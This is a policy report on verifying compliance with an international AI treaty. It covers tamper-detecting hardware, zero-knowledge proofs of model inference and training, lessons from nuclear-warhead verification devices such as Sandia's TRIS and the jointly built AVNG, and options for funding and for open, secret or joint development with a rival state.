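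Basu, now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had two papers at HOST in 2026. One was about attacking quantum computers. The other used a chip's performance counters to work out whether particular data had been used to train a model. A verifier who collects similar readings to detect training might also learn a host's secrets from them.

The university grantees in the flexHEG round (Oregon State, Southern California, and Worcester with UMass Amherst) appear to have published little under the flexHEG name since 2024. The clearest public sign of related work is the AViD talk on tamper detection by Shahin Tajik of Worcester.

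The general approach is for the verifier to record how a circuit board responds to electrical signals when the equipment is installed, then compare later measurements with this fingerprint. The response depends on the board's exact materials and layout, so a probe, a drilled hole or a replaced component changes it. Unlike an identity tag, the fingerprint cannot be moved to another board. However, heat and ageing also change it, and the host must not be able to fake the measurement. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the goal as greater robustness against states, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A funder should ask Worcester for both rates, measured on a server that has been running hot for months.

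### Proving that a model gave an answer

Academics have had more influence on zero-knowledge proofs of inference, which can show which model produced an answer while keeping its weights secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey from Shenzhen University in China, describe the main parts of the method. Put together, they work roughly like this:

1. The host converts the model's calculations to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
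2. The host runs the model and keeps every intermediate result.
3. For matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, the host proves that the sums are right with a method called sumcheck.
4. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the host proves that each input and output appears together in an agreed table.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, which takes far less work than making the proof.

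Sumcheck lets the verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so about a million terms take 20. In each round, the host sends a simple polynomial consistent with its claim, and the verifier replies with a random number. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at two points at most. If the verifier chooses from trillions of numbers, a host that sends a false polynomial will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last round, the verifier can check the claim directly. In practice, hashes usually supply the random numbers, so the two sides needn't be online together.

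Proving takes a lot of computation and memory. AI chips are fast at approximate arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on numbers of about 256 bits. It also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues cite a system that allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total to prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The system could use an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling one layer at a time. The host must also commit to all these data and move them in and out of the chip's memory.

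Newer systems save time by using smaller numbers, but this creates a new risk. Their arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, like hours on a clock, so a wrong total could look right after wrapping. Solberg (2026) used a prime of about 2³¹ in *Sable* and had to prove that no calculation in the model could exceed it.

### How far the slowdown has fallen

| System | Active parameters | Proving time per token | Hides the weights |
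|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | About 0.1 billion | About 0.7 seconds, without an AI chip | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 17 billion | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though this comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

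FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists eight contributors, five of whom hold posts at EPFL in Switzerland or at MIT. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. That is about 72 times slower per chip than ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

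A 72-fold slowdown is too much for every request but practical for a sample. As calculated earlier, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a violation if 0.1% of records contain one. If each request had 1,024 tokens, one H100 could make 3,000 FlashProve proofs in about eight hours, and an ordinary 24-thread processor could check them in about 14 hours. These proofs could replace some of the reruns in Cankaya's isolated facility, though someone would still have to link each proof to the hashes from the network tap. By default, each proof covers only one token, and covering a whole reply requires a looser test.

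The bigger obstacle is that these systems prove a whole-number version of the model, which companies do not normally run. Sable's version chose the same top-ranked token as the ordinary model at 86% of positions. A host could serve the whole-number version and accept some loss of quality. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes proving random parts of the ordinary calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A customer worried about being served a cheaper model might accept that, but a treaty host could use the replaced tokens to smuggle out data. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% requires more samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

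Song also points out that such a proof does not show which chip did the work. It cannot show that the declared chips did nothing else, so a treaty would still need taps, power sensors and inspections.

### Proving how much computation training used

Proofs of training are much less developed. Ansari ranks them among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need most. In the work that Xia and colleagues review, proving one step of fine-tuning a small part of a model took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

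*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposed a method that needs less computation. Peigné-Lefebvre works at a Paris policy institute, and the other two are at the Sorbonne. Before training, the host commits to the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the host reruns each one and proves, again by sampling, that the calculations match the earlier hashes. The proofs could enforce a training limit by keeping a running total of the computation.

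They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run, and contrast that with an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method checks only a sample and the 2% to 10% excludes the cost of making the proofs. Most of the added cost comes from making training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. This small slowdown is also encouraging for recomputation.

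Larger systems are harder because, when several chips share the work of each layer, the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, models such as Maverick that use only some of their parameters at a time, and training spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029.

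A small grant through Manifund is paying for a postdoctoral researcher to continue the theoretical work. The applicant thought the most likely way for the project to fail was that no method would be both secure and affordable. Even that result would help a funder decide whether to stop supporting the work.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) also describes itself as a proof of training, but it shows only that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took, so the proof cannot show whether the host stayed under a limit on computation. The paper's timings for models of up to 13 billion parameters are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data.

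### Why so few laboratories take part

The lack of a customer is probably the most important reason. Zero-knowledge researchers have one. Qu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both start from the customer who cannot tell which model a company is running. Two FlashProve contributors also have posts at StarkWare and Succinct, which develop zero-knowledge technology. Nobody yet buys a sensor that has to satisfy two rival governments. The comparison isn't perfect, because research on proofs needs computers, while research on tampering may require destroying expensive chips. A funder could act as the first customer by promising to install a successful sensor in a pilot and publish how it performed.

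Short grants are a better-documented problem. The flexHEG round and the Manifund grant allowed a year at most. A doctorate usually takes at least four years, so a professor could not safely hire a student with that money. USC's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice about a 2025 round, also limited the whole university to one application, for an expected $400,000. A hardware laboratory there would have had to win an internal competition before it could apply. A funder could guarantee four years of support for one student, with a separate equipment budget, and let laboratories apply directly.

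Unfamiliarity with the threat model explains less. IACR's call covers tampering and malicious circuits, so these researchers already think about attackers who hold the device. They are probably less used to a chip maker that helps the attacker, or to two sides that each need protection from the other. The 2024 workshop suggests that a short meeting can teach specialists enough to write about the subject. A funder of follow-up work could specify how much time, money and spare equipment the attacker has, and what the verifier must not learn. Ansari, like Petrie and Aarne, thinks tamper-evidence is enough for verification, which gives laboratories a more achievable target.

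The evidence on publication incentives is mixed. Neither HOST nor CHES asks for work on governance, but IEEE listed AI chip security as a hot topic for HOST, and CHES invites new public datasets. Researchers can therefore publish much of the relevant work without mentioning treaties. It may be harder to publish the dull tests that a treaty needs, such as six months of false-alarm records from a sensor that somebody else invented. A funder could pay for those tests and release the recordings so that other laboratories can use them in their own papers.

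Closed chips and firmware slow the work. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026), in *Paper accepted at CHES 2026*, note that companies usually keep processor designs secret, so outside developers may not know about features that weaken their defences. They were writing about small embedded processors, but Gu and colleagues had the same problem with Nvidia's confidential computing. In Oxford's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) suggest neutral verification bodies and ways for chip makers to share data without exposing trade secrets. Secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason for academics' low engagement, since they regularly study closed commercial chips. A funder could buy laboratories time on a shared test bench such as Amodo's and help them negotiate with manufacturers for documents. Any such deal should give the laboratory the right to publish flaws, which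 a red team also needs.

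## Using the arms-control experience of national laboratories

Government nuclear laboratories have worked for more than thirty years on how to build a device that an inspector and a suspicious host can both trust, a problem that AI groups encountered only recently. In the United States, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore develop and maintain nuclear weapons, and Pacific Northwest specialises in measuring nuclear materials. Britain's equivalent is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE).

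### Why the host and the inspector want different things

A future treaty might count individual warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement was a real warhead. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but the measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of plutonium or uranium in the weapon. In principle, an information barrier solves this problem by taking the measurement and displaying only pass or fail.

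Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that a device that measures radiation to verify dismantlement must be both certified and authenticated. Certification satisfies the host that the device leaks no sensitive information, even when it malfunctions. Authentication satisfies the inspector that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to change it.

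These goals conflict because each side wants control of the device. The host wants to build it and, once it has measured a warhead, keep it forever in case it has stored secrets. The inspector wants to bring the device, or at least take it apart afterwards. The inspector's problem, as Princeton professor Alexander Glaser described it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), is that a host who builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

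Kütt and Glaser concluded that no information barrier had ever satisfied both sides, so AI groups have no finished system to copy. They can still learn from the laboratories' mistakes and borrow their well-tested techniques.

### Sandia's device, step by step

*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes in detail the best-known attempt, Sandia's TRIS. The device compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Sandia's top priority was protecting the host's secrets, so the host supplies the equipment. Under the earlier INF and START treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors.

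A welded steel box contains two identical small computers with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret measurements, and the "black" one communicates with the people in the room. They exchange flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. An inspection goes roughly like this:

1. The inspector spends about ten minutes scanning the box with an instrument that detects tiny electrical currents in the steel. The metal in each weld crystallises in a random pattern, which identifies the box. The scan also reveals holes too well repaired to see.
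2. The inspector types in a number, and each computer uses it to calculate a hash of its own software. The results must match those from an identical box whose software the inspector knows to be correct.
3. Each side supplies a random number. The red computer combines them into a secret signing key that neither side can work out alone, and loses the key when the power goes off.
4. The device measures the background radiation and calibrates itself against the thorium in some welding rods, which emits gamma rays at known energies.
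5. It measures the reference warhead, sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands, and signs the result as the template.
6. Later, it measures another object, checks the template's signature and compares the two sets of bands.
7. The red computer sends a code number, and the black one displays the message that the two sides agreed for that number, such as a pass.

The comparison in step 6 uses a statistic called reduced chi-square, which is roughly

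χ² = (1/17) × Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here Mᵢ is the measurement in band i, Tᵢ is the template's value, and σᵢ is the difference expected from chance and normal variation between warheads. A matching object should score around 1 or less, and TRIS accepts anything below 4.

The barrier relies mainly on the code numbers. After the device has handled secret data, the red computer can send only these numbers, so even a faulty program could not print a warhead's spectrum on the screen. Software hashes and public keys also cross between the computers, but only before any secret measurement.

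Sandia's engineers later found gaps in the design. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010), the instrument that turned the detector's pulses into numbers sat outside the protected box, so a host could have altered the numbers before they reached it. The software hash also did not cover some data on a chip inside the box. A second version followed in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes another version, with a modern computer and a redesigned enclosure.

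A programme building a power monitor for AI chips could easily repeat the first mistake, because the monitor's digitiser is also a separate instrument. The programme should seal the sensor, digitiser and processor together, and list every chip that stores data.

### Tags, seals and spare devices

Inspectors use tags to identify an object and seals to show whether anyone has opened it. TRIS's steel box works as both, because its weld patterns identify it and a scan for holes can reveal tampering. Circuit boards at the ends of the box provide another seal. A thin spiral of wire covers both sides of each board, and the device checks at start-up that the wire is unbroken.

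Seals cannot help if the host rigged the device before closing it. A rigged computer might even keep a clean copy of its software and hash that copy when the inspector asks. Geelhood (2001) therefore recommended hardware laid out for easy inspection, with unused parts disabled, and as little operating system as possible. It also recommended that the host hand over the source code and the tools used to build the program from it, and that systems be chosen at random.

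Random selection eases the conflict between authentication and certification because the inspector can dismantle a device that has never measured a secret. Suppose the host delivers ten devices that should be identical, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to dismantle. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged device and dismantles a clean one. If the inspector dismantles five devices, the host does best to rig just one, but its chance of success falls to 10% and it has a 50% chance of getting caught.

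These figures assume that taking a device apart reveals any rigging, which is hard to rely on with modern chips. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents another approach, which is to supply the hardware and its software separately. This makes it harder for a host that made the hardware to prepare a matching trick in the software.

### Princeton's simpler machines

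*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that an information barrier still requires trust in its electronics, which may contain back doors. Princeton researchers have tried to avoid this problem either by never recording the secret or by using a processor simple enough to understand completely.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check for warheads. According to GlobalSpec, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total, such as 1,000. If a real warhead should add about 400 counts to a detector, the host preloads about 600. A matching object leaves only random noise around the shared total, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake makes some totals too high or too low.

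A host could try to preload the detectors so that a fake warhead would pass. The inspector can guard against this by choosing at random which set of detectors measures the reference warhead and which measures the object under inspection. A host that tailored one set to a fake would be caught half the time, and its chance of going undetected through five such tests would be 1 in 32.

This protects the host's secrets but makes authentication harder, because the inspector isn't allowed to examine the preloaded detectors. Sandia looked for a way to avoid this problem, and R&D World describes its design as a single detector inside a rotating cylinder, with a pattern of holes on one half and the inverse pattern on the other. As the cylinder turns, the signals from two identical objects on opposite sides should cancel out, so nobody has to preload a secret template.

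Kütt and Glaser addressed the problem of untrustworthy electronics by using an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped. Its designers could not have planned a back door for a treaty inspection decades later. Kütt and Glaser wrote about 4,000 bytes of software and built two expansion cards to connect a radiation detector.

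The test used small radioactive sources in a mock warhead. The valid object contained cobalt-60, and the invalid one contained cobalt-60 and a weak caesium-137 source. The Apple clearly distinguished 150 measurements of the valid object from 150 of the invalid one. At the count rates expected in a real inspection, each check would take two or three minutes. These results are good evidence that an old processor can perform the check, but nobody tried to cheat in the test, and the detector and the new cards still need authentication.

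*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept circuit that Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built from separate analogue parts at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Earlier devices recorded the full energy spectrum of neutrons that had passed through the inspected object. The new circuit counts only neutrons in a few agreed energy ranges, so less information can leak. AI groups could copy this approach by building a power sensor that outputs a few agreed statistics and never stores the full recording.

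### What carries over to a data centre

| Laboratory technique | Data-centre counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only agreed messages leave the red computer | Only a verdict leaves the isolated rerun facility | The AI servers inside are too complex to inspect |
| Both sides' random numbers create the key | Both sides' random numbers set the gateway's packet headers | Each side must trust its own generator |
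| Software hash with the inspector's number | Attestation with a fresh random number | The chip maker holds the keys |
| Radiation template | Power recording of declared work | The host may train during the recording |
| Weld pattern | Electrical fingerprint of a circuit board | Heat and age change it |
| Dismantling devices at random | Dismantling taps and sensors at random | Some changes to silicon are nearly invisible |
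| Preloaded detectors | Zero-knowledge proof of inference | It covers only declared work |
| 1970s processor | Simple device that compares two outputs | It is far too slow to process network traffic |

The rerun facility is probably the best match for the laboratories' arms-control experience. If the verifier receives 3,000 pass-or-fail answers, they carry at most 375 bytes, far too little to give away a model with terabytes of weights. The device that compares the host's output with the rerun can also be very simple. A network tap can't be that simple, because it has to keep up with the link. A 6502 processor running at 1 megahertz would be 12,500 times too slow for a 100-gigabit-per-second link, even if it handled a byte on every clock cycle.

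Warhead templates are hard to trust because the verifier must know that the original was genuine. Kimpson compares them to power recordings of declared work, which have the same problem. For warheads, the inspector can pick one at random from a missile, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. For chips, Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording. Baker and colleagues would instead record permitted work on the verifier's own machines, but those recordings might not match the host's chips closely enough.

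The analogy also fails in several ways:

- Computation has no radiation signature. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies, and no software can change them. A chip's power use depends on its software, so a host can try to make training look like something else. Ansari adds that border detectors can pick up nuclear material but not chips.
- There are far more chips than warheads. A ten-minute scan of each of 200,000 chips would take one scanner almost four years of non-stop work. Sealing whole racks of 72 would cut that to about 19 days.
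- The software changes constantly. TRIS's programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite inside the box, whereas an AI company may update its software every day. Even without an update, Kimpson found that recordings from a few minutes of one run wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggested that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a lower priority at the time, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

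Verification devices are easier to test for AI than for nuclear warheads because developers can try them on real chips. Kütt and Glaser had to use a mock warhead.

Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand (2013) proposed monitoring nuclear warheads throughout their lives, much as chips could be tracked from the factory. They noted that the sensitive data this produced would raise concerns.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra assurance about AI may expose something valuable. Nuclear laboratories know how to limit that exposure, but an AI treaty would still have to specify which facts the inspected party must reveal.

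### What the laboratories have published on AI

No nuclear laboratory appears to have publicly announced a project on verifying AI agreements. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommended setting one up in a US Energy Department laboratory, with help from Nvidia under a defence contract, but there is no public sign that the department has done so. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists no author employed by a nuclear laboratory.

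The laboratories do plenty of other AI work:

| Laboratory | Work | Date | Sponsor or intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | A joint AI strategy | March 2024 | The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons programme |
| Oak Ridge | AI to help nuclear inspectors | October 2024 | Energy Department |
| Pacific Northwest, with experts from several laboratories | Priorities for AI in nuclear security | 2025 | NNSA's international nuclear security office |

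The joint strategy, *AI National Defense Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2024), is linked to NNSA's programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) and *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) are about using AI to protect or check nuclear material. An AI treaty instead needs nuclear verification methods applied to AI.

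The closest technical work to verifying AI agreements may be a prototype described in Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a shared model without giving one another their data. But all three work for the same government, so none had to assume that another would cheat.

The gap probably exists mainly because the work has no sponsor, and the laboratories mostly do what government offices pay them to do. The July 2026 issue of *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of NNSA's nonproliferation office, has articles on reactor fuel, radioactive transport and export controls, but none on AI agreements. Arms control itself is in trouble. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February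 2026 without a replacement.

A sponsor can fund verification hardware without a signed treaty, though. In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, Seager (2007) explains that Sandia developed TRADS in 1999 for START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded. Sandia still built TRIS and its successor.

The gap also exists partly because the weapons laboratories' mission puts weapons first. National Academies material shows how specialised their verification work is. For example, Pacific Northwest's underground laboratory has some of the world's most sensitive radiation detectors, but these cannot help find a hidden training run.

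Classification is harder to judge as an explanation, since secret work on breaking into chips or monitoring foreign data centres could well exist. But that would not account for the lack of public work on shared equipment, because Sandia published TRIS's design in detail and a rival would need to inspect any device before accepting it.

### Commissioning a laboratory

A programme should begin by asking for advice. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and James McKeon, 2026) calls for technical advisers and an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. They expect politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was for nuclear weapons. They also warn that AI researchers often confuse checking that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian with checking that rival states keep an agreement about their weapons. Advisers should have experience of the second, which is closer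 to an AI treaty between rivals.

Retired laboratory engineers would be the quickest to hire, though they may need permission to discuss or publish some subjects. Two of them could read the gateway design and list what an inspector could not authenticate. If each worked 20 days at $2,000 a day, this would cost $80,000.

For laboratory work, the main routes in the United States are:

- A government office pays. NNSA's nonproliferation office would be the natural sponsor and could give a laboratory a task directly.
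- The laboratory pays. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), for example, acknowledges money from Sandia's internal research fund. This suits a small study by a scientist who already works there.
- A university leads. An NNSA-funded university consortium helped pay for *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). This could be the easiest route for work that involves foreign researchers.
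- An outside customer pays. The Energy Department usually calls this a strategic partnership project. If both sides contribute, they can sign a cooperative research agreement.

Private companies run many of the laboratories for the government, including Sandia, which a Honeywell subsidiary manages. An outside customer signs with the operating company, and the Energy Department has to approve the work. The department normally expects the customer to cover the full cost, often in advance, and does not want the laboratory to compete directly with private firms. A request to authenticate a network tap for a treaty should therefore have a better chance than a request to build ordinary taps, which might fail. In Britain, a funder would have to approach AWE, which the Ministry of Defence owns.

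National laboratories already work with the AI industry. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes $150 million in federal funding for building AI models with companies. That money is for models, so a verification project would need its own budget.

A contract with a national laboratory should cover some points that matter less with a startup. The work should be unclassified from the start, using public chips and invented data. The laboratory will still want to review papers for secrets and export-controlled information, so the contract should set a deadline for that review. It should also specify who owns the designs and whether foreign engineers can see them, since a treaty partner cannot authenticate a device from a summary.

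A good first contract would be an authentication study of the network gateway, followed by a mock inspection. If three specialists worked on the contract for six months, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, it would cost $750,000. That is nearly twice the $400,000 estimate for building the gateway, so the funder should wait until there is a working device to examine.

The mock inspection would test people as well as equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a 2010–2011 exercise in which American and British participants acted out the dismantlement of a warhead. Even between allies, confidence in the process was easy to disrupt. In a data-centre version, laboratory staff could play the inspectors and AI engineers could play the host. A few planned equipment failures would show whether the two sides can tell a fault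 from a violation.

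## Deciding whether to develop openly, in secret or jointly with a rival state

Before a programme signs a contract with a laboratory or a startup, it has to decide who may see the designs. It can publish them, keep them secret, or develop them with engineers from the rival state that will be the other party to the treaty. The choice is hard to reverse because nobody can withdraw a published design, and a rival that first sees a device when it is finished will wonder what was done to it during development.

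### The case for each choice

The argument for openness is that a government will not rely on a device for its security if it cannot examine it, and that more examiners find more flaws. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the international volume of the flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore see promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They argue that commercial chip developers rush to beat competitors, plan for weaker attackers, and sell to customers who cannot easily judge security.

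Publishing a design also shows opponents where to attack. This matters less under a treaty than in ordinary security, because the state hosting the devices can study them anyway. A design that depends on staying secret will therefore not be safe for long. Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows everything except the keys, and a verification project can do the same.

Deliberately planted weaknesses are harder to catch through open development. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency hid subtle flaws in two public encryption standards.

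A secret programme could get harsher tests, because the best attackers work for intelligence agencies, which will not use their best methods where a rival could learn them. But this favours secret testing more than secret design, since an agency can also attack a published design in private and tell the builders only what to repair. A rival that is shown only the finished device has no reason to believe that the agency reported every flaw. Secret design makes more sense for tools that the host never has to accept, such as those for monitoring foreign data centres from outside.

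Joint development is a response to the fear of planted weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie argue that if partners who distrust each other must justify every design choice, a choice with a hidden purpose will be hard to defend. Each side can also say from the start what it needs to protect. The likely drawbacks are delay and leaks, since engineers may learn things about chips or attacks that the other government wanted to keep secret. Nuclear arms control offers some evidence on both drawbacks.

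### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The official dispute was about measurement. As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, American scientists estimated the power of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

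m = A + B log q + c

Here m is the size of the seismic signal, q is the explosive power in kilotons, A and B are constants from past tests, and c corrects for differences in the rock. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so a formula based on tests there overestimates explosions in many other places. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

The US government knew that its estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but it used one about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Exchanging test data would have improved the estimates, but the treaty postponed the exchange until ratification, and it did not take place until June 1988.

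The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try their measuring methods on each other's explosions, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The United States wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which it shortens indicates the power of the explosion.

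CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismic equipment measured it at 140. The two results were compatible, because the United States claimed only that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could have produced a CORRTEX reading as high as 182. US officials declared that the test had complied. An AI agreement would need a rule for such cases before the first measurement.

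The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making ratification possible and starting cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical. CORRTEX works only for explosions announced in advance, and they cite a former Pentagon official who said opponents of a complete test ban valued this limitation because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a ban. Joint research on AI verification could also become a way to postpone limits, so sponsors should ask which limit a proposed device could help to enforce.

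The experiment took only nine months to arrange because each side brought a method it already had. It is good evidence for jointly testing separately developed equipment, but weaker evidence for joint design. To calibrate detectors in an AI version, each country could run agreed workloads on its own chips while both countries' power sensors recorded them. Without that calibration, a training detector built for Nvidia chips might be inaccurate on Chinese chips, much as the Nevada formula was inaccurate for explosions elsewhere.

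### Designing one device together

AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) was a plutonium detector with an information barrier. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the initial design, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). The United States then paid for the device, and the Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIIEF built it. Red or green lights showed whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (thresholds from *Testing the AVNG*).

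Because Russia had built the device, the Americans needed a way to check it. *AVNG system demonstration* describes the two modes that made this possible. In open mode, the device measured known, unclassified plutonium and displayed all the detector data, while in secure mode it showed only the lights. A joint audience watched both modes in the Russian city of Sarov in June 2009.

A rigged device could still give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concedes that joint measurements of known plutonium were not an ideal check. An AI rerun facility could copy the procedure by processing a public model with everything visible, then a secret model with only the verdict visible, but it would have the same weakness.

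The paper that set out AVNG's requirements appeared in 2001, so the device took about eight years. The engineers met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly calls and could email one another freely, but Luke thought they should have communicated more. Staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all caused delays.

Luke concluded that adversaries can design a device together if the problem is narrow, but thought each side should do more work alone before starting on equipment for a new agreement. AI developers can follow only part of this advice. They can keep the problem narrow by agreeing on one claim to verify, such as which model is running, but if they wait for a treaty before starting an eight-year project, the equipment will come too late.

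A state can instead show a rival a finished device. In *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, Russian visitors watched an American system, chose a sample for it to measure again, and examined the equipment after it had shut down. That gave them some chance to catch a staged result, but much less influence over the system than VNIIEF had over AVNG.

Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative in 2007. They are allies, so the project shows little about working with a rival, but they did try building equipment separately. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, reports that the partners agreed on one design and built two prototypes from commercial parts, one in each country. The first version detected cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium. The partners tested a later version on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and they wrote its software in two languages to see which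 was easier to authenticate.

The project also suggests that states can develop a device jointly without spreading dangerous knowledge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the partners used no information that could have helped Norway do this. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the device checked only whether an isotope ratio passed an agreed threshold. After eight years, the governments still called the device a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in real inspections.

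This separation is easier for a network tap than for flexHEG, because engineers can build a tap from published network standards, while a processor inside the enclosure has to be designed around how the AI chip moves its data. A joint project with China should therefore start with the tap.

### Beijing's reaction to tracking features

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator was worried that outsiders could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded that Nvidia explain the "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

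The regulator began by citing American statements rather than a discovery inside the chip. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported that the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips, apparently a reference to the Chip Security Act, and American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Ten days later, Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had called the chips unsafe and reminded consumers that they did not have to buy them.

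The episode is weak evidence that Chinese officials had found a back door, and none of these reports describes one. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips, which gave it a commercial reason to discourage purchases. But the episode shows that a proposal in Washington can be enough to make a chip suspect in China.

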